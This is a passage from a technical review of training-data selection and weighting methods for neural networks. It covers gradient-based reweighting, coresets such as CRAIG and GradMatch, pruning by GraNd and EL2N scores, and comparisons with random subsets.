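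The method would treat example 4 the same way if its label were correct but its image were unlike anything in the clean set. If the long-tail argument is right, this is a real drawback, because a few dozen clean images cannot represent every rare kind of example.

Ren and colleagues argue that weighting by loss alone cannot handle both wrong labels and rare classes, because wrong labels are a reason to trust examples with low loss and rare classes are a reason to emphasise those with high loss. Weighting examples by how well their gradients agree with those of clean data works for both. When they trained a network to tell 4s from 9s on data with 200 times as many 9s, ten clean images were enough to keep the increase in error to about two percentage points.

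They also tested the method on CIFAR images with 40% wrong labels, either spread over all classes or all set to a single "background" class. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-100, spread | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean set | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
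| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Gradient-based weights | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

The random weights came from a normal distribution with negative values set to 0, so each step ignored about half of the batch. On CIFAR-10 with label errors spread across the classes, random weighting gave 95% of the improvement without using gradients or clean data to choose the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that it acts as a strong regulariser. The gradients mattered much more when all the wrong labels named the same class. Even then, fine-tuning on the clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gradient-based weighting method also takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

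### Learned weights and domain weights

A second, smaller network can learn to predict each example's weight from the example's features, so that the weight doesn't have to be computed from scratch. Training adjusts this weighting network so that a step by the main network on the weighted batch lowers the main network's loss on the clean set. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, investigated why this approach often gives disappointing results.

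They first analysed a simpler case in which each example has its own adjustable weight. An example's weight rises if its dot product with t is above the batch's weighted average, and falls if it is below. In the batch of four, equal weights give an average of 2.75, so examples 1 and 2 gain weight. But once the weights reach 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the average is 9.2 and only example 1 still gains weight. Du and colleagues prove that if the dot products stay constant and one is the largest, that example eventually has all the weight. Ren and colleagues' method avoids this build-up because it recomputes the weights at every step.

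In practice, the dot products change as the network fits the examples, and the weighting network produces smoother weights. Even so, a single example received 5% to 25% of the total weight in batches of 64 or 256, so the weighting network's update depends heavily on which example gets the most weight. The weighting network's gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR), measured across batches, was about a tenth of the image classifier's.

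Du and colleagues propose larger batches and more informative features, such as an image's similarity to its neighbours. They tested these changes on four image benchmarks, with real and synthetic training images and test data from a different distribution:

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 68.26 |
| Weighting network, batches of 64 | 70.96 |
| Weighting network, batches of 256 | 72.68 |
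| Weighting network, batches of 1,024 | 73.75 |
| Batches of 1,024, but only the training loss as a feature | 69.85 |
| Batches of 1,024, but only the raw image as input | 68.20 |

A large batch was therefore not enough without good features. The theory behind the batch-size advice shows only that larger batches raise an upper limit on GSNR, so the measurements are better evidence. Part of the gain also comes from validation data that resembles the test data. Filtering the training images with a classifier trained on that validation data alone reached 70.86%.

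Another way to reduce noise is to give many examples the same weight. Fan and colleagues (2023), cited by Du and colleagues, learned one weight for each domain. For a language model, a domain might be web pages, books or computer code. A domain's score is the average of its examples' dot products with the target gradient. Suppose these dot products have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 30. A single example gives almost no information about the domain's value, but an average over 10,000 independent examples has a standard error of 0.3. The drawback is that if all computer code shares one weight, good and bad programs are weighted equally.

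### Matching the gradient of the full dataset

Gradient matching selects a small weighted subset, often called a coreset, whose total gradient is close to that of the full dataset. Training on the subset should then move the parameters in almost the same direction with less computation.

CRAIG, from Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, looks for the smallest subset with

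‖sum of all gᵢ − sum of γⱼgⱼ over the subset‖ ≤ ε

for every possible setting of the parameters, where γⱼ is the weight of example j. Finding this subset exactly is impractical, so CRAIG minimises an upper limit on the error. It assigns every example to the subset member with the most similar gradient and adds up the distances between them. The weight γⱼ is the number of examples assigned to member j.

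The algorithm starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the example that reduces the total distance most. For a fixed subset size, this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. For smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, suitable training on the subset ends within 2ε/μ of the best parameters, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The losses of deep networks are not strongly convex, and their gradients keep changing, so CRAIG uses a last-layer approximation and regularly selects a new subset.

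CRAIG's upper limit ignores the fact that errors can cancel. If three gradients are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), the last one with a weight of 3 matches their sum exactly, but the distances add up to 2. GradMatch, from Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *GRAD-MATCH*, therefore works with the error itself. It chooses at most k examples and their weights to minimise

‖sum of wᵢgᵢ − full gradient‖ + λ × (sum of wᵢ²)

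The λ term discourages large weights on a few examples. GradMatch uses a greedy algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit, which can be summarised in three steps:

1. Add the example whose gradient best matches the part of the full gradient that the subset does not yet reproduce.
2. Recompute the weights of all the selected examples.
3. Find the remaining error, and repeat until it is small enough or the subset has k examples.

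Suppose a dataset has three examples with gradient (3, 0) and one with gradient (0, 3), so the full gradient is (9, 3). The first three each have a dot product of 27 with it, and the fourth has one of 9. Choosing the two highest scores gives two copies of (3, 0), and no weighting of them can reduce the error below 3. With λ = 0, matching first picks one copy and gives it a weight of 3, which leaves an error of (0, 3). The other copies are at right angles to this error and can't reduce it, so matching next picks the fourth example, even though it is the least similar to the average, and the match is exact.

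The redundancy problem that Morris and colleagues found when sorting news also appeared in a 14-class text classification task. The 1,000 top-scoring passages gave 20% accuracy, compared with 40% for random passages and 60% for passages chosen one at a time.

Matching the full training gradient also keeps the effect of wrong labels. If the fourth example were mislabelled, GradMatch would still select it, whereas robust averaging methods such as M3 are meant to remove gradient components shared by so few examples. GradMatch can instead match the gradient of a clean validation set, as Killamsetty and colleagues did when some classes were rare.

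Their guarantee for the greedy algorithm is weak at realistic sizes. With λ = 0.5, their preferred value, gradients no longer than 1 and a subset of 100, it promises only about 0.5% of the best possible value of the (rescaled) objective. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. These are results for an 18-layer ResNet, with selection time included:

| Dataset | Fraction kept | Speed-up over full training | Accuracy lost (points) |
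|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7× | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 3× | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 4.8× | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 3× | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 30% | 3× | 1.3 |

The version in the table first trains on all the data for a while, then selects whole batches instead of single examples, with a new selection only every 20 passes. *KAKURENBO* (2023) criticises this schedule because the network sees only the same limited subset between selections. It also considers GradMatch impractical for training spread over many processors, which would have to exchange large numbers of gradients.

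Gradient matching can also select examples within each batch. *GRAFT* (2025) chooses varied examples from a batch, then decides how many to keep by checking how well their gradient aligns with that of the whole batch. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) tested a simpler version in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*. They ran the forward pass on the whole batch, used last-layer gradients to choose a weighted subset, and computed full gradients only for that subset.

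At a random starting point, the selected subsets estimated the full-dataset gradient more accurately than random ones, while subsets of the highest-loss examples estimated it less accurately. But on four image datasets and one set of film reviews, neither method consistently gave better test accuracy than random selection. A more accurate gradient estimate does not necessarily produce a better network, perhaps because stochastic gradient descent tolerates a lot of noise. Selection also requires extra computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so running a forward pass over the full batch to select half of it, then training on that half, takes 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 of the computation of an ordinary step. Random selection takes only 1/2.

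### Pruning by gradient length or prediction error

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores that rate each example without comparing it to others. GraNd is the length of an example's gradient, averaged over networks with different random starts. EL2N is the length of the example's error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label), averaged in the same way. Both methods discard the examples with the lowest scores.

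A short gradient limits how much an example can affect any other, because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. A long gradient means only that the effect could be large, and that effect may be harmful. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and trucks, EL2N is 0.02 for a cat that the network has fitted, 0.82 for one it has not, and 1.39 for a cat labelled "truck" that the network confidently classifies as a cat. By this score, the mislabelled image looks the most important of the three.

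Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from early in training to remove half of CIFAR-10 without lowering test accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of at most about one point. Keeping hard examples works here because the labels are mostly correct and the remaining data still includes many ordinary images. When they removed much more, accuracy dropped sharply, probably because whole groups of typical images were missing.

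They also tried training on 40% of CIFAR-10, taken from different parts of the ranking. Harder examples gave better results, but the best subset left out about 500 of the hardest. After they randomised 10% of the labels, the best subset left out more. A validation set can help to choose the cutoff, but a cutoff on difficulty can't separate mislabelled examples from rare, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-100, neither score correlated with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores.

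Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd worked even before training began. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and traced it to a software bug, although most of the other results held up. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. Du and colleagues (2026) tested GraNd in settings where training and test data differed. Filtering by GraNd averaged 67.58% and weighting by it averaged 67.73%, both slightly worse than the 68.26% from using all the data equally.

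The scores also take a lot of computation. Paul and colleagues averaged them over ten networks, and many of their results used EL2N scores computed after 20 passes over the data. That makes 200 passes in total, as many as a typical full training run on CIFAR-10. If each later run on half of the data saves the equivalent of 100 passes, the scores save computation only from the third run onwards. GraNd takes more computation, since *Finding the Muses* (2025) estimates that computing every example's gradient length takes about as much work as another training pass. Reusing the scores is realistic, however, because EL2N scores from one architecture also worked for others.

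### Comparisons with random subsets

Many studies compare their method with a random subset that stays the same throughout training. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, 2023) tested a stronger baseline, which draws a new random subset for every pass. If this baseline uses every example once before repeating any, it is ordinary training with fewer passes over the full dataset and a learning rate that falls faster.

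With 5% of CIFAR-10 per pass, fresh random subsets reached 87.1% accuracy, while the best of the methods that chose one fixed subset reached 65.7%. To make the comparison fairer, Okanovic and colleagues also let the other methods change their subsets after every pass. They either recomputed the selection with the current network or used the original scores as sampling probabilities:

| Selection method, CIFAR-10 | 5% per pass | 10% per pass | 30% per pass |
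|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random subsets | 87.1 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| CRAIG, recomputed | 70.3 | 80.3 | 85.5 |
| CRAIG, as sampling probabilities | 86.7 | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| GraNd, recomputed | 15.5 | 24.1 | 75.2 |
| GraNd, as sampling probabilities | 86.2 | 90.1 | 94.5 |

Always choosing the examples with the longest gradients worked very poorly for small subsets, although a GraNd score from a single network is also less reliable than an average over ten. Adding randomness removed most of the difference between the methods. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues, however, had found that CRAIG did better than random subsets redrawn equally often for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The studies used different networks and training settings, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

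The learning rate schedule can have a large effect on accuracy. With 10% of CIFAR-10 per pass, stopping ordinary training early gave 83.9% accuracy, while lowering the learning rate faster to fit the shorter run gave 91.7%. Killamsetty and colleagues found that GradMatch beat early stopping, but if their shortened runs kept the original schedule, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be.

Random selection has an even larger advantage when selection time is included. On ImageNet, the fastest competing method needed 250 minutes before training. Training itself took 400 minutes with 10% of the data per pass and 40 minutes with 1%, so at 1% selection made the total time about seven times as long. Fresh random subsets of 10% reached 66% accuracy, 3.5 points below full training and 11 points above the next-best method.

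*Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) gives a similar breakdown for D2 Pruning, a newer method that balances the difficulty and variety of examples. In the paper's ImageNet scenario, training the network that scores the examples takes about 623 quadrillion operations, and training the final network on the selected subset takes 280 quadrillion. So more than two thirds of the computation goes into choosing the data.

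Okanovic and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-2 on random subsets of web text. With a tenth of the compute of full training, repeatedly drawing new subsets gave 44.4% accuracy at predicting a passage's last word, and using one fixed random subset gave 43.4%. Full training gave 46.6%. Gradient matching plausibly has an advantage when a dataset contains many near-duplicates, but *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) points out that any improvement in generalisation is indirect. The method reproduces the training gradient, so it helps on new data only as much as that gradient does.
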